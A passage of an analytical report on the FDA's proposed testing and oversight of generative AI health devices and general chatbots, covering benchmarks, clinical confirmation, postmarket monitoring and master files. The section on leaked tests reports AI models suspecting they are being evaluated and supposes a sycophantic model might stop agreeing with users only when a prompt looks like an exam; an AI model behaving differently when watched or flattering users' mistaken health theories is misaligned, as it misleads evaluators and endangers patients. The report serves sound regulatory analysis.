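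The proposal has no separate element for sycophancy. False reassurance and emotional manipulation cover parts of it, but a company could test both without checking how the model responds to a user's mistaken theory. It could also test robustness just by rewording a symptom, such as changing "my chest has felt tight" to "there's pressure in my chest". A model that gave good advice for both wordings might still recommend an antacid if the user suggested the cause was indigestion.

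The scope element is poorly suited to general assistants. An insulin app that starts discussing chest pain is clearly outside its purpose, and a tester can count how often that happens. But ChatGPT is a product for any task, so nothing the man asks it is out of scope. The company would first have to define a health function with limits, the same problem Onitiu and colleagues identified in Europe.

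Two of the paper's principles would change how developers test health advice. The FDA would evaluate "the final user-facing device", configured as the public will use it, instead of the foundation model alone. For ChatGPT, that would include the crisis banner, which OpenAI's own benchmark can't assess. Whoever scores the answers would also have to be independent of the device's seller and the model's developer.

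The independence requirement applies even when the scorer is another language model. OpenAI uses its own models to grade HealthBench, so its published scores presumably would not qualify. The retest of the Mount Sinai cases suggests that an independent model can make mistakes too. Innolitics suggests checking an automated scorer against a sample that people have scored, which seems like the minimum.

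### Leaked tests and models that suspect a test

The FDA acknowledges that public benchmarks can be contaminated, meaning that the test questions have entered a model's training data. Suppose a model can answer 80% of new questions correctly, but has already seen 30% of the questions in the test and answers all of those correctly. It will score 86% (0.30 + 0.70 × 0.80), and the extra six points won't mean better answers for patients.

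A benchmark can also become saturated. If every leading model scores about 98%, the test can no longer distinguish between them, and some of the remaining "errors" may be mistakes in the answer key. The agency is also concerned that the test cases may not represent the people who will use the product.

One solution is to keep the questions secret. Wilson Sonsini reports that the FDA asks whether qualified outside organisations could hold test datasets that developers would not see, and run some of the tests. This would help, but to test a model like ChatGPT, an outside organisation usually has to send the questions to the developer's servers. Unless the developer agrees not to store or train on them, the questions could end up in the next model's training data. According to Innolitics, the agency is also considering shared benchmarks, which would let reviewers compare products. But a shared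 test would also give companies more reason to train for it.

A model can suspect that it is being tested even when the test is kept secret. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (November 2026) reports that Anthropic's new model voiced such suspicions more often than other recent Claude models. Anthropic says this makes the model's real-world behaviour harder to predict. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) adds that, in 96% of cases, a pre-release version considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

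Those tests examined unsafe behaviour by agents, so they don't show that a model gives patients better health advice when a prompt looks like a test. The possibility is still a problem for the FDA's approach because medical test cases are easy to recognise. They often list a patient's age, history and vital signs and pose a multiple-choice question, and few patients write that way.

Test awareness would probably distort scores on some of the ten elements more than others. If a model can't work out the right dose for a patient with kidney disease, recognizing a test won't help. But a model that usually agrees with users could stop doing so when a message looks like an exam question. Scores for false reassurance would then be more misleading than scores for calculation, and a sycophantic model might look safe. Messages from real patients would be a better test, as long as evaluators don't rewrite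 them as tidy cases.

### Five forms of clinical confirmation

The FDA accepts that benchmarks may not fully show how a device performs in use, so it would add what it calls clinical confirmation. The paper describes five approaches, which become more rigorous and expose patients to more risk as they go down the list:

| Approach | What it adds | What it would miss in a consumer chatbot |
|---|---|---|
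| Retrospective evaluation on inputs from real patients | Real wording and real mistakes | Answers to the chatbot's follow-up questions |
| Shadow deployment, with outputs recorded but hidden from those giving care | New cases as they arrive | Any effect of the advice on what people do |
| Standardised patients, played by trained actors | A live conversation | The fear and confusion of someone who is ill |
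| Clinicians' judgement of real cases | Expert review of the answers | Whether the patient understood and followed the advice |
| A prospective study, sometimes randomised | Decisions and health outcomes | Rare harms, unless the study is very large |

Medical schools also use standardised patients, so this is the most literal use of the comparison with clinicians. An actor can withhold a symptom until the chatbot asks about it, which would have exposed many of the premature answers that Hua and colleagues found. But unlike a real patient, the actor knows the case and doesn't have to decide whether to go to hospital.

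Shadow deployment suits hospitals better than homes. Software can read a patient's notes in the background while a doctor treats her, but no clinician is treating the man with the tight chest at home, so a chatbot has no care to shadow. A company could perhaps run its assistant silently alongside a nurse's telephone advice line.

The paper says that clinical confirmation might not require a prospective study in every case. That is sensible for software that drafts radiology reports, but a consumer chatbot could pass the other four without anyone learning whether ordinary people make good decisions with it. In the Oxford trial, the largest loss came after the chatbot had mentioned a relevant condition. According to Wilson Sonsini, the FDA recognises that it may sometimes be right to assess the person and the AI as a team. If the agency applied that to assistants for the public, it would have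 a good reason to require a trial with real users.

The FDA also has to decide how well a device must perform. Axios' *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors* (2026) quotes the agency as suggesting a comparison with a panel of qualified clinicians or with "a median clinician in practice". These standards can differ considerably. If three doctors each get 80% of cases right and make their mistakes independently, a majority of them will be right about 90% of the time (0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2). A chatbot that was right 85% of the time would be more accurate than the median doctor but less accurate than the panel.

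Digital Health Insights asks whether software must be right the first time, given that doctors often revise a diagnosis. For the man with chest pain, a second attempt may come too late. But if a user reports four weeks of thirst and tiredness, a chatbot that first suggests the wrong cause and then recommends a blood test has done little harm. The acceptable number of attempts should therefore depend on the symptom.

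The agency also asks whether it should sometimes compare a device with the care people would get without it, including delayed care or no care. OpenAI's argument about access relies on this comparison, which could justify a chatbot that performs worse than a doctor.

The FDA also leaves open how large these studies should be. It concedes that they may have too few participants to measure effectiveness in the traditional way, and asks how companies should choose a sample size.

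### Less evidence before sale and more afterwards

The FDA is considering whether to "accept greater premarket uncertainty" about a device's benefits and risks in return for closer monitoring once it is on sale (p. 19). Of the agency's proposals, this one would change device review the most. The maker could repeat the benchmarks on a schedule and after changes to the model, have independent clinicians review a sample of real conversations, or watch for signs of declining performance. The agency also asks whether other AI systems could do some of this monitoring, and who would test them.

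Innolitics strongly favours the exchange. It argues that a study before sale examines one version of a model, on one group of people, months before launch, and can bankrupt a small company before it earns anything. Monitoring can catch failures that nobody predicted. Innolitics sells regulatory work to device companies and has lobbied for this change since 2024, but its point about versions is sound. Real conversations also avoid some of the problems with benchmarks, since the users are not following a script and there are fewer signs of a test for the model to detect.

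However, some users will encounter failures before the monitors do. Suppose a chatbot has a million health conversations a week and gives dangerous advice in one out of 10,000. If clinicians review 1,000 random conversations a week, they will take ten weeks on average to find a dangerous answer, and by then the chatbot will have given about 1,000. Reviewing more conversations about chest pain and fewer about exercise would shorten the wait. Reviewers would still see only the advice, not whether the user went to hospital.

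Lenz, a device regulation expert, doubts that the change would be easy. She writes that some of the monitoring ideas may need new legal authority, and that the FDA's device centre has been reluctant to let evidence collected after a product goes on sale replace evidence collected before. An agency that approved a product on less evidence would also need to be willing to withdraw it quickly, which would be hard if millions of people used it every week.

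People disagreed about monitoring well before this paper, when the FDA asked about the real-world performance of AI devices. According to Healthcare Dive, patients called for stronger reporting after sale, while device companies opposed new requirements and wanted the agency to use its existing rules. Medical groups said reporting should be the manufacturers' job.

### Master files and updates to the underlying model

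Many device companies build on a model that belongs to someone else, so they may not know how the developer trained it. The FDA suggests that developers could voluntarily submit this information in a Foundation Model Device Master File. The FDA would keep the file confidential, and a device company could refer to it in an application if the developer gave permission.

Brigid DeCoursey Bondoc, a lawyer quoted in Morrison Foerster's *4 questions about the FDA’s approach to generative AI* (2026), compares this to a drug in a gel capsule. The capsule's manufacturer may not want to tell the drug company what is in it, but the FDA needs to know. For a language model, the agency would like to see the architecture, the sources of the training data, known failures in health care, benchmark results for different groups, and a commitment to give notice of updates.

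A master file would not authorise the model for any medical use, and the device company would still have to prove that its own product was safe and effective. The capsule comparison is also weaker than it looks, because a capsule has a stable recipe, whereas a list of a model's training data doesn't show how the model will answer the man with chest pain. The commitment about updates may be the most useful part of the file.

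Updates are a problem because the developer can change the model after the device company has finished its tests, so the product can start giving different answers even if the company has done nothing. The FDA asks how companies should detect such changes and mentions contracts and technical controls as possible methods. Innolitics recommends negotiating the right to stay on a fixed version, and has proposed rerunning a performance test every night. A nightly test would quickly reveal changes in the answers it covers but could miss others. A fixed version lasts only as long as the developer keeps running it.

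The FDA notes that developers have "limited incentive to disclose" this information. A master file could give a developer some incentive by helping it sell its model to device companies. It would be much less useful for ChatGPT, because OpenAI supplies both the model and the product and could give the agency the same information directly.

### What the comments asked for

The comment period closed on 19 October. RAPS's *GenAI* reports that the FDA received more than 500 comments, with widely varying advice. The AMA took a broad position, calling for risk-based oversight that protects patients while supporting innovation.

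Health care providers were more specific about responsibility. Vaidya (2026), in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, reports that provider groups want technology companies held accountable for the safety and performance of these devices, arguing that the makers are best equipped to evaluate them. Doctors stand to benefit from this position, but it is fair when they can't inspect the model. It is harder to apply when the device company can't inspect the model either. Accountability would then have to extend to the model's developer, at least for information that only the developer has.

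Because the Chamber also speaks for makers of foundation models, its letter gives some idea of what AI developers want. The Chamber supports using the two scales to guide how developers manage risk and gather evidence, but it doesn't want a device's position on the grid to determine its legal class or route through review, which existing law already governs. It asks for examples of when shadow deployment would produce good enough evidence. It agrees with the FDA that tests should count the harm from sending people to hospital unnecessarily as well as the harm from failing to send people who need to go.

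### Whether general assistants would ever take the tests

The paper applies only to medical devices, and Covington's lawyers point out that it doesn't explain when a generative function is one. The FDA says that companies are deploying generative AI in health care for many purposes, "some or all of which" may fall outside the focus of its device oversight, but it gives no criteria for identifying them. An assistant could therefore give advice that the grid ranks as high-risk without having to take the tests.

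The Chamber wants the FDA to decide whether each function is a device before placing it on the grid, which is the correct legal order. It also asks the agency to clarify that safeguards alone don't determine whether a function is a device. That would help OpenAI answer the argument that training ChatGPT to handle symptoms carefully is evidence of a medical purpose.

The Chamber also warns that sharp boundaries within the grid would encourage companies to design around them. The sharpest boundary is between products the grid covers and products it doesn't. A company that sells a chatbot for assessing chest pain could face most of the ten elements, followed by clinical confirmation and monitoring, but OpenAI faces none of this as long as ChatGPT's answers about chest pain are not a device function or the FDA chooses not to regulate them.

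Wilson Sonsini thinks the grid probably offers some insight into where the FDA might stop exercising enforcement discretion. If so, the FDA has to reconcile the grid with its older policy of leaving lower-risk functions alone. Those functions include a questionnaire that recommends a type of health care facility, but advice about whether to go to an emergency department for chest pain ranks high on the grid. The FDA could exclude urgent symptoms from the older policy or limit it to questionnaires with fixed answers. Either change would leave an assistant like ChatGPT with less protection.

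So far the agency has done neither. A government spokesperson told MedTech Dive in September that the paper would inform future guidance, and Reuter reported in November that the FDA still planned to develop a policy. There was no public sign of draft guidance by early December 2026.
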